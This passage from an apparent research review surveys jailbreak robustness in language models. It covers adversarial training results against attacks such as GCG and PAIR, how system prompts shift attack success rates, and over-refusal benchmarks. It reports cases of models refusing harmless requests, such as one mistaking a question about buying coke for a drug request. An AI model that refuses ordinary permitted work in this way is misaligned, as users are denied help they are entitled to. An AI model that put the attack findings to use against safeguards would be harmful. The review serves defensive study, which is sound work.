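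Even the combined method did badly against an attack it had not been tested on. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on 100 JailbreakBench requests. One attack used a separate language model to write natural-sounding prompts likely to lead to a harmful answer. The table gives ASRs for versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations of the request | Natural-sounding prompts | Any attack |
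|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| New method from Hu and colleagues | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

These defenses greatly reduce GCG's success rate, as the original papers reported. But nobody could tell from the results for GCG and PAIR that another attack would succeed on more than three-quarters of the requests. Some of the high rates may reflect false alarms, because Hu and colleagues collected several answers per prompt. The same judge also scored the other columns, however, and the rates there are often close to zero.

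Hu and colleagues blame the choice of training prompts. Adversarial training tries to lower this average:

average over training prompts x of [ the highest loss at x + δ, for any allowed change δ ]

The search for δ makes the model more robust near each training prompt. It does nothing for natural phrasings far from all of those prompts, such as the same request in another language or the past tense. A stronger search around the same prompts might not help much with these phrasings either.

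They therefore trained on prompts from the same kind of prompt-writing model and added internal attacks to each one. Using 16 different prompts per harmful request instead of one lowered the ASR for natural-sounding prompts from 54% to 22%. When models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the one trained on prompts that worked well against the original model resisted 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for the one trained on prompts that rarely worked.

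Both parts of the method seem necessary. Without the internal attacks, the attack success rate fell further for natural-sounding prompts, to 23%, but rose from zero to 88% for random variations of the request.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the gap between the risk on their generated prompts and the risk on real ones is at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the two sets of prompts differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If the maximum loss is 10 and the difference is 0.2, the bound is 4. The theorem supports using more realistic prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safe, because ε is unknown and the logarithmic losses used in training have no natural maximum.

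The drop from 98% to 32% is also weaker evidence of general resistance than it looks. Hu and colleagues trained on prompts from the same source as the attack, so they tested the model against a familiar attack, much as testing R2D2 against GCG does. The new method's low rates under GCG and PAIR are better evidence of generalization, but the older defenses do about as well there, and a new attack could reveal another weakness.

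Results for the same defense can also vary between papers. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded only 7.5% of the time against R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues and Zou, Phan and colleagues both found rates close to 60%. *MixAT* also reports that at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the published model with latent adversarial training, but on 67.5% after retraining with the public code. For circuit breakers, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the published Llama-3-8B version scored higher than the original on a conversation test, while a retrained version scored slightly lower. A single published model may therefore be weak evidence of what its training method normally achieves. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which provides the software Hu and colleagues used, describes the field's existing code as fragmented and often buggy.

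### Model size and the cost of attack and defense

An attacker who fails can run a longer search, and a developer can respond with more adversarial training or a larger model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how these choices affect each other. The study tested Pythia, a family of models with closely matched training, in ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

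Most of the experiments test classifiers. The researchers replaced each model's final layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on tasks such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. An attack succeeded if adding a suffix made the model mislabel an example it had labeled correctly.

Before adversarial training, the effect of model size on vulnerability depended on the task. For film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. For picking the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. The results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed.

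In the study's one test of refusal, GCG succeeded less often against larger Qwen2.5 chat models. Unlike the earlier studies of size, this test compared several small models from one family. It supports the idea that larger models can refuse more robustly, at least up to 14 billion parameters. But it covers only one family, and HarmBench found no such improvement between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the older Qwen Chat. Howe and colleagues think the Qwen2.5 models improved with size because larger models learn more from each safety example.

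Their adversarial training experiments give this explanation some support. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total compute because each round used more.

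Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing an attacker would need to keep the ASR at 2% as the defender trained for longer. The relation was roughly:

attack computing needed ∝ (computing spent on adversarial training)^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. With an s of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute the attacker needs. If both doubled their compute, the attack would succeed more often. The exponent describes how these compute requirements grow, not whether an attack takes more or less compute than the training. A developer also trains the model only once, while an attacker using a separate search for each input has to run a new search every time.

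The balance between attack and defense shifted toward the defender as models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defense if the trend continues, but no model they tested had reached that point. The prediction also depends on the attacker continuing to use an attack similar to the one used in training.

Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted a weaker search that added a suffix, but their resistance fell when the researchers moved the added text away from the end of the input. When the text was near the end, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model reliably kept its resistance. Even a large model can therefore learn a defense that depends on where the attack appears.

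### From classifiers to chat models

Some of these findings probably apply to refusal. In chat models, adversarial training with R2D2 and the later defenses also works well against familiar attacks but less reliably against new ones. Howe and colleagues' refusal test is consistent with the view that size can help once a model has had safety training.

The relation between attack and defense compute is harder to apply to chat models because Howe and colleagues measured it only for classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, but a chat model that starts to comply can still refuse later in its reply. Attackers can also rewrite a chat request completely, while the attacks in the classifier experiments only added text to an existing input.

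A classifier's answers are also easier to score, because no judge has to interpret them. Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training usually maintained or improved accuracy on clean examples, but a chat model may become more robust partly by refusing more harmless requests.

The classifier experiments also used GCG during training, and training with attacks on activations, which need less compute, might change the balance between attack and defense. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) studies such methods but also tests them on classifiers and leaves open-ended answers for later work. The compute results therefore apply most directly to the classifiers that companies use to filter prompts and replies. Measuring the same relation for refusals would require adversarially training chat models of several sizes, then attacking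 each with increasing amounts of compute.

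## What the system prompt contributes

A system prompt, which the deployer places before the user's message, can make a model refuse more often. Unlike safety tuning and adversarial training, it doesn't change the model's parameters, and anyone who controls the prompt can change or delete it. Researchers often test each model with its developer's system prompt, so differences in how well models resist attacks may partly come from their system prompts rather than their training.

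### Text in the prompt and behavior in the parameters

A safety prompt in the model's context can influence every token of the reply, but only until someone deletes it. Developers can instead train the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method called context distillation. Meta did this in the last part of Llama 2's safety tuning.

Meta placed a short safety prompt, s, before an adversarial request, x, and had the model write an answer, y. It then removed the safety prompt and fine-tuned the model to give the same answer to the request alone:

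y drawn from π(y | s, x)

loss = −log π_new(y | x)

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time without the safety prompt and 99% of the time with it. Training the model on answers written with the prompt raises its refusal rate without the prompt toward 99%.

Distilling a safety prompt into answers to ordinary requests caused more false refusals, and even on adversarial requests it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague warnings. Meta therefore applied the method only to adversarial requests, and kept the new answer only if its safety reward model scored it above the original. Safety prompts that named the type of risk and outlined a suitable answer raised these scores more than general ones did.

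Distilled behavior has a clear advantage in an open-weight model, because a user can leave out the system prompt but not the training. Its robustness to attack is less clear. Context distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning, and in Meade and colleagues' experiments, GCG quickly broke refusals learned that way. Meta didn't release a chat version of Llama 2 trained without context distillation, so outsiders can't measure how much it contributed.

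### Models tested under different instructions

Llama 2's original default prompt instructed the model to be safe as well as helpful, and listed several kinds of harmful content to avoid. It also included instructions to give socially unbiased answers and avoid false information. Vicuna's default prompt only describes a conversation with an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Qwen Chat's default prompt is a single sentence that describes the model as a helpful assistant.

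Chao and colleagues ran the JailbreakBench tests on Llama 2 with its safety prompt and on Vicuna with its minimal one. The 77-point gap they found between the two models under GCG therefore includes any effect of the prompts. The gap in how often the models refused harmless requests may include such an effect too.

HarmBench also specifies each model's default prompt, so its comparison of Llama 2 Chat with Vicuna and Qwen Chat has the same problem. Arditi and colleagues consider this rule sensible for a model that users reach through a company's service, where they can't remove the system prompt, but less suitable for an open-weight model. Tests with default prompts compare models as their developers shipped them. To separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, researchers would also have to run each model with each prompt, because one model might respond more to a safety prompt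 than another.

Meta later stopped recommending the safety prompt as the default. In a notice in the *Llama 2* code repository, it said it was responding to user feedback and wanted to reduce false refusals, which overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause. It kept the prompt as an example for people to experiment with. "Llama-2-7B-Chat with default settings" can therefore mean the model with or without the safety prompt, and readers have to guess which if a paper doesn't specify.

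Meta's advice for newer models also favors less cautious instructions. In a reply to pcuenq's *Update chat template*, which proposed a change to the prompt format for Llama 3.2, a Meta representative recommended using no system prompt unless the model has tools. For Llama 4, Meta suggested a prompt meant to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, according to a copy of its documentation in *Suggested System Prompt*.

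### The same models with and without a safety prompt

Arditi and colleagues weakened each model's refusals by removing the refusal direction from its parameters. They then gave the model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, once with its default system prompt and once with none. The table shows the share of requests each edited model carried out.

| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
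|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's safety prompt lowered the attack success rate by 54 to 59 percentage points, while Qwen's minimal prompt made little difference or raised it slightly. With the default prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate was 57 points lower than Qwen-7B-Chat's, but with no system prompt it was 5 points higher. For the two larger pairs of models, removing the prompts shrank the gap from more than 70 points to about 15.

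This comparison probably exaggerates how much the system prompt contributes to the difference between unedited models. Removing the refusal direction takes away much of what the models learned from safety tuning, so their remaining resistance depends more on the prompt. But the prompt still had a large effect on Llama 2 after this edit, so it must work at least partly through signals other than the refusal direction.

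The wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain its effect. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's safety prompt to the edited Qwen models, the rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one. They also tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model from each family in 12 setups, most of which included a safety instruction. Llama 2's rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 therefore seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, presumably because of its training.

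Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing in the software forces a model to obey its system prompt. Models learn to prioritize it during training, so some can do this more reliably than others. In one test, the researchers gave five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek a system prompt containing one to 20 simple rules for a text adventure game. The models followed a few rules fairly well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew, even though the users' messages were not adversarial. A safety instruction may likewise become less reliable when a deployer adds it to a long list, although this test did not use safety rules.

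Adding example conversations to a safety prompt can help or hurt, depending on how the prompt is framed. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* compares two kinds of safety prompt on six types of ready-made jailbreak. The examples raised the safe-response rate by an average of 2.0 points when the prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and lowered it by 6.6 points when the prompt made safe answers the model's task.

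The paper attributes the drop to the examples, which draw attention away from the instruction. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction followed by 450 tokens of examples would receive 10% of it. But a description of a safe assistant would also draw attention away from the instruction, so this can't explain the opposite effects without a further assumption.

### Ordinary prompts under a fixed attack

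System prompts that weren't written with safety in mind can still change a model's robustness. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, from August 2026, reports tests of seven open models with system prompts describing five personalities: open to experience, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and neurotic. The researchers first attacked each model in its default state on 50 AdvBench requests, then reused the resulting attack prompts unchanged with each personality prompt in place.

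The three attacks were PAIR, a search guided by the model's token probabilities, and a search that evolves handwritten jailbreaks. GPT-4 judged the replies. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate (ASR) in the default state, and the range in parentheses covers the five personality prompts.

| Model | PAIR | Probability-guided search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
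| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% (0–8%) | 2% (10–58%) | 16% (16–18%) |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% (0–14%) | 14% (6–38%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% (4–6%) | 88% (72–84%) | 0% (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% (2–12%) | 90% (38–86%) | 54% (2–58%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% (12–18%) | 92% (90–96%) | 86% (76–90%) |
| Mistral-7B | 16% (12–26%) | 98% (92–100%) | 8% (8–20%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% (26–40%) | 96% (94–98%) | 82% (82–86%) |

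Without an attack, the harmful compliance rate was 0% for every model under every system prompt, so a test with only plain requests would have missed all these differences.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts raised the ASR above its default level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the default and the five personality prompts were all equally likely to have the highest ASR, with no ties, a personality prompt would have the highest in 17.5 combinations on average. Half of the 18 increases are also only two or four points, or one or two requests out of 50.

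The largest changes are too big to dismiss this way. Under the probability-guided search, the conscientious prompt raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 2% to 58%. Under the evolutionary search, the same prompt had no effect on that model, while the agreeable prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 54% to 2%.

Some of the personality prompts have some bearing on safety, although the researchers describe them as irrelevant to it. The agreeable prompt describes someone who values morality and tries to do the right thing, which could encourage refusals. But the conscientious prompt, which mentions caution, produced the largest rise, so a prompt's apparent meaning is a poor guide to its effect.

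On all 520 AdvBench requests, the same prompt raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 1.5% to 53.9%, so the rise from 2% to 58% is not an accident of the small sample. But on two other sets of requests, the attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a personality prompt. Those zeros are probably reliable, because the judge for those sets matched refusal phrases, which tends to overcount successes.

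The 2% starting point also looks unusually low. Chao and colleagues reported an ASR of 90% for a version of the same attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, even with the safety prompt. In the 2026 tests, the default rate rose to 20% when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, and the differences between system prompts shrank.

The paper doesn't specify which system prompt, if any, the default state included. If it was Llama 2's original safety prompt, each personality prompt would have replaced it, and some of the rise would come from losing the safety instructions.

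An attacker who knew the system prompt could also prepare the attack with that prompt in place. The researchers tried this with the probability-guided search and found no consistent increase in ASR. Rates changed by at most 12 points, and about 80% of the resulting suffixes were identical to the originals.

### Role prompts and changes of wording

To test more realistic instructions, the researchers took 15 role prompts, such as an English tutor or a data analyst, from a public collection written by users. They ran the attack prompts saved from the probability-guided search on the two Llama 2 models with each role prompt in place.

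All 15 prompts raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR), from 2% to between 10% and 86%, averaging 52%. This is consistent with the default state having included protective text, though the attack prompts may also have been close to succeeding already. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the default ASR was 14%, 11 prompts raised it and three lowered it, with results from 4% to 64%.

The same role could have opposite effects even on models from the same family. With the data analyst prompt, the attack success rate was 74% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one. With the philosophy tutor prompt, it was 24% on the smaller model and 64% on the larger one. Testing a deployer's system prompt on one size of a model may therefore reveal little about how well another size resists attacks with the same prompt.

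The researchers also reworded each personality prompt in ten ways and tested the results on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The personalities' ranking by average ASR stayed the same, and personality accounted for about 74% of the variation among the reworded prompts. But wording also affected ASR. The original agreeable prompt had an ASR of 6%, below the default 14%, while its rewordings ranged from 8% to 32% and averaged 18.4%. Testing only the original would have suggested that an agreeable personality protects the model.

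### A signal that tracks the changes

The researchers looked for a signal inside Llama-2-13B-Chat that could explain these differences. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt for each of the 50 requests under the default state and each of the five personalities, 300 cases in all. They trained a simple classifier to separate successful attacks from failed ones and used its weights to define an axis in the activations. Each case's score was its projection onto this axis.

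On cases held out from training, a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 97% of the time. System prompts with higher average scores also had higher attack success rates (r = 0.94).

This correlation is partly built in. The researchers fitted the axis to attack outcomes, so a system prompt that leads to more successes will tend to have a higher average score. The same 50 requests also appeared under every system prompt, which may have made the held-out cases easier to classify. Applying the axis to the 15 role prompts was a harder test. A success still scored higher than a failure 89% of the time, but the correlation with ASR fell to 0.61.

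The paper interprets the axis as related to refusal but does not claim that it causes the changes in attack success rate. The axis differs from the usual refusal direction, which researchers estimate by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. If the interpretation is right, the result would fit Ball and colleagues' analysis of suffixes. A system prompt could change how strongly a request activates refusal, and therefore how much a suffix has to weaken the refusal signal. To test this, researchers would have to change the signal directly while keeping the system prompt the same.

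### How much of the difference a prompt can explain

The personality prompts also allow a fairer comparison of Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, because both models received the same prompts. Across five prompts and three attacks, Llama 2 had the lower ASR in all 15 comparisons, by 22 to 86 points. Its original safety prompt can't explain this result, because the personality prompts don't contain that prompt's safety instructions.

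A system prompt also isn't enough to make a model robust, since Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat was easily broken even though it had the same system prompt as the original.

The system prompt could therefore explain much of the size of the gap between Llama 2 and other families, but probably not why Llama-2-7B-Chat is more resistant than Vicuna in the first place. When two models have similar resistance, the prompt can change which one is more resistant. Under the probability-guided search, the ASR was 88% for Llama-3-8B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B in the default state, but 80% and 38% with the extraverted prompt.

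The 2026 study proposes a measure of how much a model's robustness depends on the system prompt:

stability = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of the ASRs across system prompts

For Llama-2-7B-Chat under the probability-guided search, the six attack success rates (ASRs) are 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 20 percentage points, or 0.20, so the stability is 0.60. Vicuna-7B has a stability of 0.98 because the attack nearly always succeeds against it. A high stability score is therefore reassuring only when the ASRs are low.

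A low attack success rate (ASR) under one system prompt is weak evidence that a model is robust under others. Developers who claim broader robustness should specify the prompt they used and test others that deployers are likely to write. The highest ASR across those prompts is a more cautious measure than the average, but it tends to rise as researchers try more prompts. A fair comparison therefore requires testing every model with the same set.

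## Whether robustness costs over-refusal and helpfulness

A model that refused every request would resist every attack, so refusing more is one way to become more robust. To learn whether making a model more robust would make it refuse more, researchers have to measure the same model before and after a change. Comparing different models can show only whether those that refuse more harmless requests also resist attacks better, because the models differ in many other ways.

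### Two tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process. There are 25 questions for each of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in video games. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, most of them made by changing a few words in the safe ones, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

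Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with its original safety prompt and labeled the replies by hand. The model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it couldn't help anyone obtain illegal drugs. They call this lexical overfitting, where the model reacts to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole question. They suspect that words like "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests in the safety data, but they couldn't check this because Meta hasn't published the data.

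Newer models can answer nearly all of the safe questions in XSTest, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write toxic prompts and then rewrite each one as several harmless prompts on a similar subject. One rewritten prompt asks how to create street art while avoiding legal consequences. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, which left about 80,000 prompts. The test also includes 600 toxic prompts to check that models still refuse when they should.

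Cui and colleagues also made a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three of six large models had refused. Refusal rates are far higher on this subset than on the full set of 80,000 prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard prompts but only 6.8% of the full set. Claude 3 Opus, one of the six models used to pick the hard prompts, refused 91.0% of them and 9.0% of the full set.

Some of the hard prompts may deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were actually toxic. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so the hard subset probably contains a larger share of them.

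### Whether models that refuse more are safer

Cui and colleagues tested 32 open and closed models on the hard prompts and the toxic ones. The models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They conclude that most models' safety comes with over-refusal. The choice of hard prompts doesn't explain this pattern, because the rank correlation is about 0.88 for the 20 models with published results on the full set.

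There were still large exceptions. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of GPT-4 Turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard prompts, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo version answered 37.9% of the toxic prompts and the GPT-4 Turbo version only 3.5%.

The 2026 audit by Hasan and Biswas seems to contradict the general pattern, in which models that refuse more harmless prompts comply with fewer harmful ones. Across the audit's 21 open models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench's prompts, Airavata did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and complying with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%). DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones.

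Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that refuses readily has high refusal rates on both. Hasan and Biswas counted a response to a harmful prompt only if its content was unsafe, so they treated a safe answer the same as a refusal. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, Cui and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.0%, while Hasan and Biswas rated only 0.46% of its responses as unsafe. The studies' different judges may explain part of this gap, but many of the answers that Cui and colleagues counted were probably harmless.

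Airavata also strongly affects the audit's result. Without it, the rates in the paper's appendix give an r of about −0.38. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong tradeoff to none. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.32 with Airavata included, still much weaker than the pattern Cui and colleagues found.

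The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. Cui and colleagues tested several model versions from each of a few major developers, and versions from the same developer often behave alike. The audit included more models from smaller developers, some of which did badly on both measures. A model that has had little safety training, or that can't understand requests well enough, can refuse harmless prompts and answer harmful ones.

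Judging errors could weaken the correlation too. Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but not on harmful compliance rates (r = 0.356). A standard formula estimates how much such errors shrink a correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If agreement between the judges indicates how reliable each measure is, measured correlations would be about 0.59 times their true size. A true correlation of −0.89 would then appear as about −0.53, so unreliable judging could hide much of a strong relationship but probably not all of it.

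The audit's check against human judgment doesn't settle which judge is better. One researcher labeled 50 responses on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. These figures can't both be right, because a label can't match both judges when they disagree.

The ranking of models by over-refusal also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Llama-2-7B refused 10.38% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and Baichuan2-7B refused 5.63%. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama-2-7B refused less often than Baichuan2-7B, at 6.62% versus 23.12%.

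The audit's XSTest over-refusal rates are probably too low. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of responses out of all 450 questions, safe and unsafe, but over-refusal should be measured on the 250 safe ones. If the audit did divide by 450, Llama-3-8B's reported 4.22% would be 19 refusals, or 7.6% of the safe questions. Even with this correction, Airavata refused only 2.8% of the safe questions, compared with more than 40% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

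Unnecessary refusals can also affect some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In an example from Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### From plain requests to attacks

Neither correlation shows whether models that refuse more are harder to attack. Both studies measured safety with unmodified requests, and the audit used no optimization attack. The closest evidence comes from combining the audit's OR-Bench results with Xu and colleagues' tests of 13 attacks. The table includes the three open models named in both the audit and those tests, although the Mistral-7B versions may differ.

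| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance, no attack | Average ASR, 13 attacks | ASR, search most similar to GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 41.6% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 56.6% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 61.9% | 91% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both refuse almost all undisguised harmful requests. Llama refuses harmless requests about 14 times as often as Qwen, and the average success rate of attacks on it is 15 percentage points lower. Perhaps Llama refuses anything near a sensitive subject, so a disguised harmful request is still close enough to be refused.

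Two models can't establish that robustness increases over-refusal. Even if the two were unrelated, the model with the higher over-refusal rate would have an even chance of also having the lower ASR. The models also differ in developer, pretraining and safety data. More extensive safety training could have made Llama both more robust and more prone to over-refusal, without either causing the other. Mistral fits the same pattern, but if robustness and over-refusal were unrelated, three models would still fall in this order one time in six.

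Whatever Llama gained from its broader refusals, if anything, did not protect it from the search most similar to GCG.

In HarmBench, GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B in 34.5% of cases and against Baichuan2-7B in 80.5%. Llama 2 over-refuses more than Baichuan2 on OR-Bench but less on ToxiGen, so the comparison gives only mixed support to the idea that broad refusal protects a model. HarmBench also ran Llama 2 with its safety prompt, which would have made it more resistant.

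### Two ways to refuse more attacks

A simple example with invented numbers shows why robustness might or might not come with over-refusal. Suppose a language model gives each prompt a harm score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. An attack lowers a harmful prompt's score by 2.

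| Toy model | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance, no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Harmful prompts average 6 instead of 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold makes the toy model more robust, but it refuses about seven times as many harmless prompts. Separating harmful from harmless prompts more clearly makes it even more robust without increasing over-refusal. Both improved versions comply with almost no plain harmful requests, so tests with plain requests would hardly distinguish them.

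Real models could combine these changes in any proportion, and either could explain a low ASR. A third possibility is lexical overfitting, where the score depends too much on certain words. Such a model would refuse harmless questions containing those words and answer harmful ones that avoid them, so over-refusal would be a sign of weakness under attack.

### What training against attacks costs

R2D2, which trains a model on GCG attacks that are updated throughout training, was an early test of whether robustness has to reduce helpfulness. Mazeika and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks in which a language model grades the answers out of 10. The R2D2-trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 5.4 for Koala 13B. The researchers conclude that training against automated attacks doesn't necessarily harm performance.

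None of these models shows how R2D2 would have scored had it been trained without the attacks. Mistral's developers trained the Instruct model with different data and methods, so the half-point difference could have other causes. Zephyr-7B scored 7.34, but it isn't a clean comparison either, because it had extra DPO training for helpfulness.

An average conversation score can also hide unnecessary refusals. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) counts how often models refused questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Of 5,700 questions on 57 subjects, Zephyr-7B refused none and R2D2 refused 308, or 5.4%. Zephyr's extra DPO training may again contribute to the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because most models in the test refused no exam questions before adversarial training.

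The paper introduces two training methods that attack a prompt's numerical representation instead of its text. One, labeled UL, trains the model to answer attacked prompts with a fixed refusal. The other is based on IPO, a preference-training method related to DPO. The table shows how many of the 5,700 questions each model refused.

| Model | Before | After UL | After IPO method |
|---|---|---|---|
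| Gemma | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 20 | not listed |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 217 | not listed |

The same method can cause much more over-refusal in one model than in another. UL led to 20 refusals in Mistral and 217 in Zephyr, although Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. IPO caused fewer refusals than UL in both models that received it. But the count relies on the word "Sorry," the first word of UL's fixed refusal, so it could miss refusals worded differently.

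Despite its extra refusals, R2D2 was not reliably safe. The same paper reports that politely worded versions of harmful requests succeeded against it 12.5% of the time, and that the judge sometimes missed harmful answers. R2D2 seems to react partly to wording, since it refuses some exam questions but answers some politely worded harmful requests.

Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, seem to reduce general ability only slightly. Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on logic, arithmetic, calculus and other tasks with and without several defenses, and accuracy fell slightly with circuit breakers. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning and say the design of the training loss largely limits it. They did not measure over-refusal, and a model could refuse more harmless questions about medicines or crime without losing accuracy on these tasks.

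Qi and colleagues' training for deeper refusals and Ben-Tov and colleagues' change to attention also lowered scores on general tests by only about two points. Neither result shows how the models responded to harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Teaching a model to reason about safety before it answers can cause over-refusal too. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) tested one such method on XSTest and found that models became more likely to refuse the unsafe questions. The Llama and Vicuna models also seemed more likely to refuse the safe ones. The paper attributes this to the large number of refusals in their earlier training, which the new training reinforced. If so, a model that already refuses too much may be a poor starting point for further safety training.

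### What prompts and filters cost

Adding a system prompt allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison because the model's parameters stay the same. Röttger and colleagues ran Llama-2-70B-Chat and Mistral-7B on XSTest with and without a safety prompt. Each cell in the table lists the rate of full refusals, then the rate of partial refusals.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
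|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Mistral, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral, safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |

The safety prompt raised Mistral's full refusals of unsafe questions by 64 points and of safe ones by about 9. It raised Llama 2's full refusals of unsafe questions by only 2 points, because the model already refused nearly all of them, but raised its full refusals of safe questions by 24. This helps explain the complaints that led Meta to withdraw the prompt as a default.

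XSTest doesn't measure resistance to attacks, so it may understate how much the prompt helped Llama 2. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment on models with weakened refusals, the same prompt prevented many harmful answers. A safety prompt can therefore help a model under attack even if it seems useless on plain requests.

Cui and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they added a prompt asking for helpful and safe answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts, but also by about 55 points on the hard harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. Over-refusal would increase less in ordinary use, because few users would send prompts as borderline as those in the hard subset.

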